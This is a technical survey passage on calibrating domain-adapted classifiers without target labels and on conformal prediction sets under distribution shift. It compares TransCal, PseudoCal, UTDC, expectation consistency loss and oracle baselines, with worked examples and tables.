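| Adaptive ECE with Meta | 8.7% | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| Adaptive ECE with ATC | 10.1% | 5.7% | 8.0% |
| Adaptive ECE with Projection Norm | 11.6% | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Adaptive ECE with the true accuracy | 6.2% | 2.3% | 5.8% |

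On each dataset, the better the accuracy estimate, the lower the calibration error. ATC worked reasonably well here even though the models were adapted, so the danger described above did little harm in these cases. A method such as BNM, which raises confidence much more, would be a harder test.

Newer estimators still need an assumption. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) addresses image classification under covariate shift. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reweights the source data so that selected statistics match the target's, while changing the source distribution as little as possible. The latter paper describes the problem as ill-posed when the target can differ from the source in arbitrary ways.

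### When the accuracy estimate assumes calibration

The simplest estimate of target accuracy is the model's average confidence, which equals accuracy if the model is calibrated on the target. Using this estimate to calibrate the model is therefore circular. In the three-bin example, the average target confidence is 0.86, which would make the ratio 0.99 instead of 0.8. UTDC would then estimate an average gap of only 0.03 and leave the model almost unchanged, although the true gap is 0.16.

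Estimates based on disagreement have the same problem, though it is less obvious. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) describes training the same network twice, with different random choices during training, and measuring the share of unlabelled images on which the two networks disagree. This share is close to their error rate.

To see why, suppose we train many networks and look at the images that 80% of them classify as A and 20% as B. If the group is calibrated, the true class is A for 80% of these images and B for the other 20%. A randomly chosen network is then wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 0.32.

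Now suppose that class A is correct for only half of such images in a new domain. The networks vote as before, so they still disagree on 32% of the images, but a randomly chosen network is now wrong on 50%.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. The difference between disagreement and error can be no larger than a certain calibration error, but measuring that calibration error on the data in question takes labels. They also show that the theory applies equally to a single model's probabilities, where the "disagreement" is the model's own predicted error rate.

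Kirsch and Gal found that calibration does not stay about the same from one dataset to the next. Groups of networks were less well calibrated the more their members disagreed, even on familiar data. The estimate is therefore least reliable on difficult images, where people would most want to use it.

Disagreement between two models can still give a correct estimate of accuracy without calibration. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives an example with four images and two classes. The first model is right on two images. The second is also right on two but is always certain, so it is badly calibrated. The models agree on two of the four images, so their agreement rate of 50% equals the first model's accuracy.

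This works because, with two classes, the models' agreement equals the first model's accuracy whenever both are wrong as often as only the first is right. Images that both get wrong add to agreement but not to accuracy, while images that only the first gets right add to accuracy but not to agreement. This condition is weaker than calibration, but nobody can check it without labels. If both models learned the same misleading cue, they would often be wrong together, so the estimate would be too high.

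### The expectation consistency loss

PseudoCal and UTDC adjust a trained model with one temperature, whereas Dong and colleagues retrain the model. Their expectation consistency loss penalises the model when source and target images given the same confidence differ in their average chance of being classified correctly.

The network gets an extra output head, a small additional layer on top of the shared features. For top-label calibration, the head learns from source labels to estimate h(x), the chance that the main prediction for image x is right. The shared features stay fixed while the head learns, and engineers can calibrate the head on source data. They then sort the images from both domains into confidence bins and calculate

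loss = Σ (share of target images in the bin) × |average h over source images in the bin − average h over target images in the bin|, summed over all bins.

The first section's sharp and blurred X-rays all had a confidence of 0.80. If the method works, their average h would be 0.80 at the first hospital and 0.72 at the second, where more of them were blurred. If all images were in this bin, the loss would be 0.08.

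The loss falls to zero if the model learns to give sharp images a confidence of 0.90 and blurred ones 0.70, matching its accuracy on each kind. Each bin then holds only one kind of image, so how common each kind is no longer matters, and the model is calibrated in both hospitals.

A loss of zero does not guarantee calibration, because the formula compares the two domains with each other, not with the stated confidence. If the model gave sharp images a confidence of 0.99 and blurred ones 0.85, the loss would also be zero. Dong and colleagues therefore add this loss to the ordinary log loss on labelled source images, which discourages such errors in the source domain. They weight the two losses to be about equally large.

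They also have versions for class-wise and canonical calibration, in which the head estimates the chance of each class.

### Training on small batches

Ordinary bins are hard to use in training because a tiny change in confidence either leaves an image in its bin or moves it to another, so there is no gradient to follow. Dong and colleagues instead count each image partly towards several bins, giving more weight to bins whose midpoints are closer to its confidence. With midpoints at 0.75 and 0.85, an image with confidence 0.80 counts equally towards both.

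Small training batches are the other problem. Dong and colleagues use batches of 100 images, which would put only about seven in each of 15 bins. Chance differences then inflate the loss, as they do the ECE on small samples.

Their solution is to store a running average of h for each bin in each domain and update it slightly after every batch. The model trains on how far each image's h is from the stored average for its bin, while a separate step draws the source and target averages together. They prove that the gradient from a batch is correct on average if the stored values do not depend on that batch and each image's share of each bin is fixed. However, these shares depend on confidences that change during training. In tests on two transfers, this version usually gave better calibration than applying the loss directly to each batch.

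### The costs and limits of retraining

Unlike temperature scaling, retraining can change the labels the model predicts. In Dong and colleagues' tests of top-label calibration, it changed accuracy by between −1.5 and +2.1 percentage points. The method also requires labelled source data and the freedom to change the model, so it does not suit a hospital that has received only a finished model.

The method's main assumption is covariate shift, so it cannot correct for a difference in labelling habits between two hospitals. Dong and colleagues say that it does not cover label shift either.

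The method can also fail when covariate shift holds, because the head learns only from source labels but has to estimate the chance of a right answer on target images. If the first hospital had no blurred X-rays, the head might estimate the same 90% chance for them as for sharp ones. The loss would then be zero, and the method would not correct the model's overconfidence on blurred images.

Something like this may have happened in Dong and colleagues' hardest digit test, in which networks trained on two sets of handwritten digits were tested on photographs of house numbers. An image of a 3 is labelled 3 in either domain, so covariate shift is a reasonable assumption, but the images look very different. For a ResNet-20, the loss reduced ECE from 68.2% to 36.8%. With PseudoCal, which does not require the domains to look alike, ECE was 48.2%, probably because the model made so many confident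 mistakes on the photographs.

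## What is an oracle baseline, and how close do label-free methods come to it?

A calibration error is hard to judge on its own. An ECE of 8% is good if the best possible ECE is 7%, but poor if it is 1%. Researchers therefore also report an oracle baseline, the result they get using target labels that a real user would not have. The rows for real target labels in earlier tables are oracle baselines.

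### Temperature scaling with target labels

The usual oracle is ordinary temperature scaling fitted with the target images' true labels. Hu and colleagues choose the temperature that gives the adapted model the lowest log loss on the target images, then measure the ECE on those same images. Penso and Goldberger do much the same, but choose the temperature with the lowest adaptive ECE.

Two other reference points need no target labels. The ECE with no recalibration shows whether a method helped at all. The ECE with a temperature fitted on labelled source data shows whether the method was worth the extra effort, since anyone with such data can fit that temperature in minutes.

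The oracle's error is rarely zero, because it uses the same temperature at every level of confidence. Suppose a two-class model has confidence 0.95 on half of the target images and is right on 80% of them. On the other half, it has confidence 0.70 and is right on 70%. Only the first half needs correcting, but any temperature that lowers 0.95 also lowers 0.70.

| Temperature | Confidence where 80% are right | Confidence where 70% are right | ECE |
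|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no recalibration) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.075 |
| 1.89 (lowest log loss) | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.058 |
| 2.12 (lowest ECE) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.051 |

An oracle fitted by log loss isn't even the best temperature for ECE, so a label-free method could beat it by luck.

Chance also keeps the oracle's ECE above zero. Two of the four Office-Home domains, product photos and ordinary photographs, contain about 4,300 images each. Even a perfectly calibrated model's ECE would average about 1.9% on 4,300 images if its predictions were spread evenly over 15 bins and all levels of confidence. The oracle of Hu and colleagues averages 2.1% on these two domains, so much of this error may be noise.

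Fitting and scoring the oracle on the same images makes its calibration error look too low. Suppose a model always has confidence 0.90 and is right on 75% of all target images, but on 80 of the 100 that have labels. The oracle lowers the confidence to 0.80 and gets an ECE of zero on those 100 images. On new images, its ECE would be 0.05. With one parameter and thousands of images, the effect is small, probably under a percentage point. It would matter more for a flexible correction such as matrix scaling, or for a target set of a few hundred images.

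A low oracle ECE does not make the confidences useful. Hu and colleagues applied their oracle to an ATDOC model after one training step, when it was right on 2% of images, and the ECE was 0.0%. With 65 classes, a very high temperature gives every answer a confidence of about 1.5%, which is close to the model's accuracy but doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

### An oracle that retrains the network

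Dong and colleagues use a stronger oracle in their 2026 comparison. They train the network with target labels and include a smooth version of the ECE in the training loss. Training can change every weight, so it can lower confidence on one kind of image without changing it on another, which a single temperature cannot do.

On the transfer from ImageNet photographs to sketches, this oracle had an ECE of 1.3% to 1.5% with three networks. The temperature oracles of Wang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues had ECEs of 3.6% to 5.9% on the same kind of transfer. Some of that difference must come from the use of different models. But a method that looks close to one oracle could look further from the other, so readers can't interpret "close to the oracle" without knowing which oracle was used.

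Even the stronger oracle is not a strict limit on label-free methods. In one test by Dong and colleagues, in which a wide ResNet-50 classified sketches, the label-free expectation consistency loss reached 2.67% and the oracle 2.69%, a difference within the variation between runs.

### The share of the gap

The gap between no recalibration and the oracle gives a scale for comparing methods:

share of the gap closed = (ECE before − ECE after) / (ECE before − oracle ECE).

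A method that changes nothing scores 0%, one that matches the oracle scores 100%, and one that makes calibration worse has a negative score.

On nine Office-Home transfers with CDAN, Wang and colleagues reduced the average ECE from 26.8% to 13.5% with TransCal and to 16.8% with a temperature fitted on source data. Their oracle reduced it to 6.2%, so TransCal closed 65% of the gap between the original ECE and the oracle's, and the source-fitted temperature closed 49%.

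The other three transfers, which start from product photos, are in the appendix. Over all 12 transfers, the averages are 27.9% without calibration, 18.1% with the source-fitted temperature, 15.6% with TransCal and 6.2% with the oracle. (The main table and the appendix give different figures for some of the other transfers, and these averages use the appendix.) TransCal's share of the oracle's improvement falls to 57%, against 45% for the source-fitted temperature, so its lead is smaller.

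Hu and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2024, covering six adaptation methods on each of four datasets. The table gives the average ECE, with the share of the gap closed in brackets. CPCS is Park and colleagues' weighting method, and an ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks.

| | Office-Home | DomainNet | Office-31 | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 17.1% | 12.6% | 11.3% | 16.2% |
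| Source-fitted temperature | 9.5% (51%) | 9.2% (30%) | 10.3% (11%) | 12.7% (23%) |
| CPCS | 17.1% (0%) | 8.8% (34%) | 15.4% (−47%) | 13.8% (15%) |
| TransCal | 10.3% (45%) | 17.7% (−45%) | 7.0% (48%) | 7.2% (59%) |
| Ensemble | 13.2% (26%) | 10.0% (23%) | 8.2% (35%) | 14.0% (14%) |
| PseudoCal | 5.2% (80%) | 2.8% (86%) | 5.2% (69%) | 4.5% (77%) |
| Oracle | 2.2% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 1.1% |

PseudoCal, which fits a temperature to blended target images, is the best label-free method on all four datasets. TransCal is second on two of them, but on Office-Home it does worse than a temperature fitted to source data, and on DomainNet it does worse than no calibration.

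PseudoCal's results varied between models more than its averages show. On Office-Home, it closed 89% of the gap for MCC but only 64% for BNM, the smallest share for any model. BNM was the worst calibrated model to begin with, and its ECE was still 11.1% afterwards.

The share can mislead when the gap is small, so it is only useful alongside the ECE itself. When PseudoCal worsened ATDOC's calibration on Office-31's DSLR pictures, the share was −98%, but the ECE rose by only two percentage points.

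### Penso and Goldberger's method, and a partial oracle

Penso and Goldberger tested UTDC, their method based on estimated target accuracy, on three kinds of adapted model. On Office-Home it closed 90% of the gap in adaptive ECE for CDAN+E, 82% for DANN+E and 64% for DANN. DANN is an older adversarial method, and the E marks variants that add entropy minimisation. Neither this study nor the one by Hu and colleagues compared UTDC with PseudoCal, so it's hard to say which is better.

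UTDC given the true target accuracy is a partial oracle, since it uses one number computed from the target labels. Comparing it with the full oracle helps show where the remaining error comes from.

| Adaptive ECE, averaged over three adaptation methods | VisDA | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| UTDC with estimated accuracy | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| UTDC with true accuracy | 2.3% | 5.8% |
| Temperature fitted on target labels | 2.0% | 1.3% |

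On VisDA, nearly all the remaining error came from the accuracy estimate, but on DomainNet a perfect estimate would have removed less than a quarter of the remaining error. Most of the rest probably comes from the assumption that accuracy falls by the same proportion in every confidence bin.

### Why the studies disagree about TransCal

Three studies have tested TransCal on Office-Home with CDAN or its variant CDAN+E, and the two later ones found that it performed worse than a temperature fitted on source data.

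| Study | No recalibration | Source-fitted | TransCal | Oracle | Share closed by TransCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 12 transfers | 27.9% | 18.1% | 15.6% | 6.2% | 57% |
| Hu and colleagues, 12 transfers | 14.6% | 7.9% | 11.3% | 2.7% | 28% |
| Penso and Goldberger, 9 transfers | 31.3% | 16.8% | 22.1% | 5.4% | 36% |

Hu and colleagues' models were much less overconfident to begin with, which seems to explain most of their result. Here is how TransCal affected their MCD models on DomainNet.

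| Target domain | ECE before | ECE after TransCal | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 9.6% | 21.5% | 31 points |
| Paintings | 7.4% | 25.0% | 32 points |
| Photographs | 3.8% | 27.5% | 31 points |
| Sketches | 12.9% | 19.0% | 32 points |

The better calibrated a model was before TransCal, the worse calibrated it was afterwards. If the models went from overconfident to underconfident, their average confidence fell by the sum of their calibration errors before and after. That sum is between 28 and 33 points for ATDOC, MCC and CDAN, so TransCal apparently lowered confidence by about 30 points regardless of how overconfident the model was.

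A cut of that size is nearly right for a model that is overconfident by 25 or 30 points. On DomainNet, TransCal reduced BNM's ECE from 24.3% to 5.9%, lower than PseudoCal's 7.1%. The models in the 2020 paper were about as overconfident as BNM, so they would have benefited too.

TransCal failed for Penso and Goldberger, although by that account it should have worked there too, since their models were overconfident by 31 points and they used the code of Wang and colleagues. It failed for the opposite reason, because its temperatures were too low. They averaged 1.57, compared with 2.86 when fitted to the target labels. On the three transfers from product photos they were between 0.95 and 1.03, so TransCal barely changed the models' confidence, and the ECE stayed above 30% on average.

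TransCal also did poorly on transfers from product photos in the 2020 paper. Its average ECE on the three such transfers was 24.3%, compared with 23.3% for a temperature fitted on source data. It did best on transfers from ordinary photographs, where the figures were 11.7% and 16.3%. Wang and colleagues omit product photos as a source from their main table, and Penso and Goldberger omit ordinary photographs, so each study's omission happens to favour its own conclusion.

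The choice of transfers does not fully explain the disagreement between papers. On the six transfers that both tables include, TransCal beat the source-fitted temperature in the 2020 paper (13.2% against 16.4%) but lost to it in the later one (16.3% against 14.2%). The disagreement is larger on VisDA. TransCal reduced the ECE of an MCD model from 25.7% to 7.8% in the 2020 paper, and Hu and colleagues also found a large improvement, but Penso and Goldberger found that it raised the average error from 31.6% to 38.7%. They tested different adaptation methods, which may or may not be the reason.

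TransCal also does poorly on other measures. For DANN on Office-Home, it worsened the Brier score from 0.75 to 0.81 and the log loss from 2.75 to 3.72. UTDC improved both.

Wang and colleagues expected problems with TransCal when the domains remain very far apart after adaptation, when either dataset is too small to estimate the weights, or when the class frequencies change. These warnings are sensible but hard to turn into a rule for when to use the method. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, TransCal did its worst on DomainNet, even though that is one of the larger datasets.

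### Reviews, missing classes and street scenes

TransCal's most consistent results are on text. On the Amazon reviews, Wang and colleagues measured an average ECE of 16.7% before calibration, 9.2% with a source-fitted temperature, 5.9% with TransCal and 2.2% with the oracle. TransCal closed about 75% of the gap between the uncalibrated model and the oracle, and it improved calibration on every transfer. The source-fitted temperature worsened calibration on four transfers, all from electronics or kitchen appliances to books or DVDs. From electronics to DVDs, for example, it raised the ECE from 10.3% to 17.3%, while TransCal lowered it to 8.4%. The later studies tested only images, so nobody has checked this result as they did the Office-Home one.

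Hu and colleagues also tested Office-Home with some source classes missing from the target, a form of label shift. PseudoCal still closed 76% of the gap to the oracle, lowering the average ECE from 14.8% to 6.2%, compared with the oracle's 3.6%. For models trained with PADA, an adaptation method designed for this situation, TransCal raised the ECE from 11.1% to 20.9%.

PseudoCal worked much less well on models that label pixels. These models had learned from computer-generated street scenes and were applied to real streets without any adaptation. When the source was scenes from the video game GTA5, PseudoCal reduced the ECE from 7.9% to 5.7%, while a source-fitted temperature reached 4.6%, an ensemble 2.7% and the oracle 0.5%. When the source was SYNTHIA, another set of artificial scenes, PseudoCal did better than the source-fitted temperature and the ensemble, but it only reduced the ECE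 from 23.1% to 16.0%, and the oracle reached 4.5%. PseudoCal may do worse here because blending two pixels doesn't imitate a difficult pixel well.

### The hardest transfers

According to Penso's thesis, existing methods often fail when the domains differ greatly. The clearest example from source-free adaptation is the DINE model on the ImageNet sketches. PseudoCal reduced its ECE only from 58.9% to 47.8%, while the oracle reached 5.9%, so PseudoCal closed just 21% of the gap to the oracle. The oracle's result shows that a good temperature existed, so the difficulty lay in finding it without labels.

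The sketches alone don't explain this, because PseudoCal closed 87% of the gap on the same transfer for SHOT, another source-free method. Dong and colleagues later applied PseudoCal to three networks with no adaptation, and it reduced their errors on the sketches from 56–69% to 13–17%. These results support the suspicion in the previous section that PseudoCal fails on DINE because DINE itself trains on blended images.

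In the digit test by Dong and colleagues, the photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) are harder for every method. DRL, a 2023 method, is based on distributionally robust learning, which trains for the worst shift within a chosen range.

| ECE on house numbers | LeNet-5 | ResNet-20 | DenseNet-40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 61.9% | 68.2% | 80.8% |
| TransCal | 63.7% | 59.4% | 72.9% |
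| PseudoCal | 52.4% | 48.2% | 64.7% |
| DRL | 23.7% | 40.1% | 42.0% |
| Expectation consistency loss | 21.5% | 36.8% | 38.4% |
| Oracle (trained with target labels) | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The expectation consistency loss closed 66% of the gap for LeNet-5, against 16% for PseudoCal. But it still left an ECE of 21.5%, higher than most adapted models in this section had before recalibration. It beat DRL by only about two points for LeNet-5, and both results varied by 1.5 to 2 points from run to run.

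The newer methods differ less on easier transfers. Dong and colleagues compared the expectation consistency loss with PseudoCal in 24 tests of top-label calibration. The loss had the lower ECE in 23, but by less than one percentage point in 14 of them. A user who can't retrain the network, or has no source data, would often get nearly the same calibration from PseudoCal.

### Choosing a method without labels

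The researchers who produced these tables had the target labels. A user without them can run the same methods but cannot tell which ones make calibration worse, and some often do. Hu and colleagues report results for six adaptation methods on four target domains in each of Office-Home and DomainNet, for a total of 48 cases.

| Method | Cases in which it raised the ECE |
|---|---|
| CPCS | 23 of 48 |
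| TransCal | 22 of 48 |
| Source-fitted temperature | 4 of 48 |
| Ensemble | 0 of 48 |
| PseudoCal | 0 of 48 |

The source-fitted temperature raised the ECE in four cases, each time by less than 0.6 points, while TransCal raised it by as much as 24 points. PseudoCal never raised the ECE in this comparison, but on another dataset, Office-31, it raised SAFN's ECE on the DSLR pictures from 6.2% to 7.9%.

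Users can at least see when two methods disagree, and this puts a limit on how good both can be. Temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged, so if two temperatures give average confidences m₁ and m₂, the mean-residual bound implies that

error₁ + error₂ ≥ |m₁ − m₂|.

The MCD models on DomainNet were right on 55% of images. If they were overconfident before TransCal and underconfident after it, their average confidence was about 63% before and 32% after. A user could conclude from those two figures that at least one was off by 15 points or more, but could not tell from the unlabelled data that the larger error came after TransCal.

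Calibration methods can all err in the same direction, so agreement among them doesn't show that they are right. For CDAN+E on the transfer from product photos to clip art, Penso and Goldberger found a temperature of 0.50 with CPCS, 0.96 with TransCal and 1.72 with source labels, compared with 3.49 with target labels. Using the average of the first three, or even the highest, would have left the model far too confident.

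Published averages can mislead someone choosing a method, because in each of these four studies the method with the best overall results was the one the study introduced. This needn't be dishonest, since researchers naturally develop a method on the kind of model and dataset they later report. But it makes tests by other groups much more informative, and TransCal has done poorly in those. PseudoCal has done better. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, it was usually close behind their own method, except on the house numbers and a few other transfers.

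A small labelled sample is enough to detect the worst calibration errors. With 100 labelled target images, the margin of error on accuracy is about 10 points, which is small enough to detect that a method has left confidence 23 points too low, but too large to distinguish an error of 3% from one of 9%. Someone with 100 labels could also skip the comparison and fit a temperature to them directly. For a model that is right 58% of the time, as the DomainNet models were on average, sampling error would put the average confidence off by about 4 points. That is slightly worse than PseudoCal's average ECE of 2.8% on DomainNet and much better than the 9.2% from a source-fitted temperature. Fitting to the labels also requires no assumption about how the domains differ, provided that the 100 images are a random sample of the target.

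## Can prediction sets give a guarantee after transfer?

The methods so far try to correct a model's probabilities, and none of them can guarantee the result without target labels or an assumption about the shift. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, replaces the model's single answer with a prediction set, a list of labels guaranteed to include the true one at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90%. This rate is called the coverage. The usual guarantee fails when the domain changes, and attempts to restore it face many of the same problems as calibration.

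### From nine labelled cases to a threshold

The common version, split conformal prediction, uses labelled cases that the model was not trained on. *Split Conformal Classification with Unsupervised Calibration* (Mazuelas, 2025) describes the steps.

1. Give each labelled case a score that is high when the true label looks implausible to the model. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability of the true label.
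2. For n cases and a coverage of 1 − α, multiply n + 1 by 1 − α and round up. The score with that rank, counting from the lowest, is the threshold.
3. For a new case, return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a clinic has nine labelled X-rays, three possible diagnoses and a target of 80%. Their scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.60, and a set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.40.

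| Probabilities of diagnoses A, B and C | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | A |
| 0.50, 0.42, 0.08 | A, B |
| 0.38, 0.35, 0.27 | empty |

If the new X-ray comes from the same population as the nine, its true label's score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. The set includes the true diagnosis if that score is among the lowest eight, which has probability 8/10. In general, if no scores are tied, coverage is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

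This argument holds even if the probabilities are miscalibrated. With two classes, temperature scaling changes the scores but not their order, so an overconfident model and its recalibrated version produce identical sets. Correct coverage is therefore not evidence that a model's confidence can be trusted.

The 80% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With nine cases, coverage varies between samples with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With 1,000 cases and a target of 90%, Mazuelas found coverage between 89% and 91% in about half of his trials.

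### Weighting the scores after a change of domain

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the labelled cases and the new case are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. If the nine X-rays come from one hospital and the tenth from another, the tenth may tend to score higher, in which case its ten possible ranks are no longer equally likely.

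Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured the loss of coverage on 1,503 recordings of noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five features. The outcome is a number, so the prediction sets are intervals. With a target of 90%, average coverage was 90.2% on ordinary test data but 82.2% after they resampled the test data to make some feature values more common. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, report that standard conformal prediction also fails for language models under domain shift.

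Tibshirani and colleagues' remedy for covariate shift, weighted conformal prediction, counts each score in proportion to its case's importance weight (how much more common such inputs are in the target domain). For a new input x, labelled case i gets the share

w(x_i) / [w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)].

The threshold is the lowest score at which the total share of all cases up to that score reaches 1 − α. The new case also has a share, but its true score is unknown, so the method treats that score as infinite.

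Suppose that, of the nine X-rays, only the one with score 0.85 is blurred, and that the weights are 0.56 for clear images and 5 for blurred ones, as in the earlier example. For a new clear X-ray, the weights add up to 10, and the eight clear cases make up only 44% of that, so the threshold rises from 0.60 to 0.85. The set then includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. For a new blurred X-ray, the weights add up to 14.4, and all nine labelled cases together make up 65%. This is below the required 80%, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains all three diagnoses. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) states that, in general, the threshold is infinite whenever the labelled cases' shares add up to less than 1 − α.

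With the true weights, coverage is at least the target under covariate shift. On the wing data, it returned to 90.8%, and to 91.0% with weights estimated by a domain classifier. This test was easy because the data had five features and one of the two domain classifiers could represent the shift exactly. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the same approach handles label shift. The theory is less complete for estimated weights. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) notes that a 2024 paper left open exactly how coverage varies when the weights are estimates.

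Images are much harder to handle. Ying, Guo and colleagues (2024) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification With Multiple Sources* that weights computed on raw images often degenerate, which leaves sets that are empty or contain every class. When they moved the domains apart in a simulation with a single input feature, overall coverage stayed above 90% only because more and more intervals became infinite. Coverage among the finite intervals fell below 90%. High average coverage therefore doesn't show that the individual sets are useful or reliable.

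Ying and colleagues propose computing the weights from features that overlap between domains and retain all the information relevant to the label, but they assume such features are available. They also combine several source hospitals by voting. To guarantee 90% coverage, they build a 95% prediction set from each hospital's data and keep the diagnoses that appear in more than half of the sets.

### Pseudo-labels in place of target labels

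Angelman, Nizhar and Goldberger (2025), in *Calibrating Without Labels*, use no source data. Their method, source-free conformal prediction, treats the source model's own predictions on target images as labels and sets a threshold in the usual way. They tested it on more than 100 domain shifts against a conformal oracle, which sets its threshold from real target labels. They report coverage comparable to the oracle's and consistently better results than weighting, which performed poorly even when source labels were available.

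Pseudo-labels are useless for fitting a temperature because they treat every prediction as correct. But a conformal threshold depends only on the ranks of the scores, and when the model classifies an image correctly, the pseudo-label is the true label, so the score is exactly right.

The damage from the other images is limited. A set can miss the true label only if the pseudo-label's score is above the threshold, which happens for a share α of images at most, or if the prediction is wrong. Therefore

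coverage ≥ 1 − α − error rate.

If a model is 95% accurate on the new domain, prediction sets built for 90% coverage are guaranteed at least 85% there. Building them for 95% coverage raises the guarantee to 90%. If the model is less than 90% accurate, this bound cannot guarantee 90% coverage at any setting. Without labels from the new domain, accuracy can only be estimated, so even the weaker guarantee depends on that estimate.

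Overconfidence can push coverage far below the target. With the simple score, a threshold probability above 0.5 allows at most one label per set, so coverage cannot exceed accuracy. BNM's average confidence on Office-Home's clip art is about 94%, so pseudo-labels would probably put the threshold probability above 0.5, and coverage would then be no higher than the accuracy of 54%.

With other scores, the set can more easily include the true label when the top prediction is wrong. An adaptive score, for example, adds a label's probability to those of all labels ranked above it. If the threshold is 0.97 and four labels have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the running totals are 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and 1.00, so the set contains the first three labels.

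Mazuelas tested pseudo-labels with an adaptive score on nine datasets and found them unreliable even without a change of domain. With a target of 90%, coverage ranged from 62% on forest types to 88% on CIFAR-10, where the classifier's error rate was only 4%. He argues that pseudo-labels work only when the classifier is so accurate that prediction sets are hardly necessary. His own method chooses label weights that make the unlabelled cases statistically indistinguishable from labelled training data. Its coverage was 89–91% on eight of the datasets and 85% on the ninth, which has 26 classes. But the method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled data come from the same population, so it does not solve the transfer problem.

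### How far coverage can fall

Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, derive a bound that depends on the source model and the size of the shift:

target coverage ≥ 1 − α − R − L × D.

R is the model's ramp loss on source data. This loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 when the true class's raw score leads by at least 1, and in between for a narrower lead. D is the average distance that images of each class have to move to turn the source domain into the target domain. L limits how fast the lead can change as an image moves. If the target coverage is 80%, R is 0.10 and L × D is 0.15, the actual coverage is at least 55%.

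The bound assumes that the class frequencies stay the same and that the images within each class change by a limited amount. It does not assume covariate shift, so it covers some cases where weighting would be wrong. But measuring D requires target labels, because D compares images class by class. Engineers without those labels have to assume a value for D.

Siahkali and colleagues also tested the method on three image collections, after altering the images' appearance and adding noise. Their score is based on the lead, so each pseudo-label set contains one label or none. The table gives coverage for a target of 80%, with the average number of labels per set in brackets.

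| Images and shift | Source labels | Pseudo-labels | Source-tuned | Target labels (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, mild | 72% (0.7) | 78% (0.8) | 90% (1.0) | 80% (0.8) |
| MNIST, strong | 24% (0.4) | 33% (0.8) | 53% (2.3) | 80% (5.5) |
| CIFAR-10, mild | 76% (0.9) | 70% (0.8) | 90% (1.5) | 80% (1.0) |
| CIFAR-10, strong | 30% (0.8) | 29% (0.8) | 78% (4.8) | 80% (5.1) |
| CIFAR-100, mild | 75% (4.5) | 42% (0.8) | 93% (15.2) | 80% (5.8) |
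| CIFAR-100, strong | 56% (5.0) | 26% (0.8) | 86% (24.6) | 80% (17.1) |

With pseudo-labels, the prediction sets contained one label for about four-fifths of the images and were empty for the rest, however strong the shift. On CIFAR-100, pseudo-labels did much worse than a threshold taken unchanged from the source. These results are far less favourable than Angelman and colleagues' and show that success depends on the model and the score. A lead-based score is an especially hard test because it rules out sets with several labels.

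The "source-tuned" column shows Siahkali and colleagues' own remedy. It replaces the pseudo-labels of uncertain images with random labels, which have higher scores and so raise the threshold. The method uses labelled source data to set how uncertain an image must be before its pseudo-label is replaced, so it is not source-free. Siahkali and colleagues prove that its coverage is never lower than with plain pseudo-labels, but not that it reaches the target level.

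The drawback is larger sets. On mildly altered CIFAR-100 images, the remedy lists 15 labels where the oracle needs about 6. At equal coverage, the two produce sets of nearly the same size, so the extra labels come from a threshold that is too high. On strongly altered MNIST digits, the threshold is too low. *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes adjusting the sets with unlabelled target data. In Siahkali and colleagues' tests, one of its methods, which scales scores by the model's uncertainty, had coverage of 84–95% on CIFAR-100 but only 39% on the strongly altered CIFAR-10 images.

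Even the oracle's sets can be too large to be of much use. On the strongly altered digits, they contain more than five of the ten possible answers on average. Their coverage is correct, but the model no longer recognises the digits well enough to keep the sets small.

### What 90% coverage means for one patient

Coverage is an average over cases, so it is not the chance that a particular answer is right. Suppose a method returns one diagnosis for 600 patients and two for 400. The single diagnosis is right for 510 of the 600, and the pair includes the right one for 390 of the 400. Coverage is 90%, but a single diagnosis is right only 85% of the time. A method that returned every label for a random 90% of patients and an empty set for the rest would also have 90% coverage, but its sets would contain no information about the diagnosis.

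Prediction sets cannot give a useful guarantee for each individual input. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that any method with such a guarantee for every possible distribution of continuous data must return intervals of infinite average length.

Coverage for each class is a more realistic goal, and the overall average can hide failures on individual classes. If 5% of patients have a disease and all their prediction sets miss it, overall coverage is still 90% as long as coverage for everyone else is about 95%. In tests on images and on recordings of human actions, Han and colleagues found that good average coverage after a shift could hide severe failures on some classes.

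Their remedy is to set a separate threshold for each class, using labelled target cases. For 90% coverage in each of ten classes, with 95% confidence, their formula requires at least 57 labelled cases per class. A class with fewer gets an infinite threshold, so the method includes it in every prediction set.

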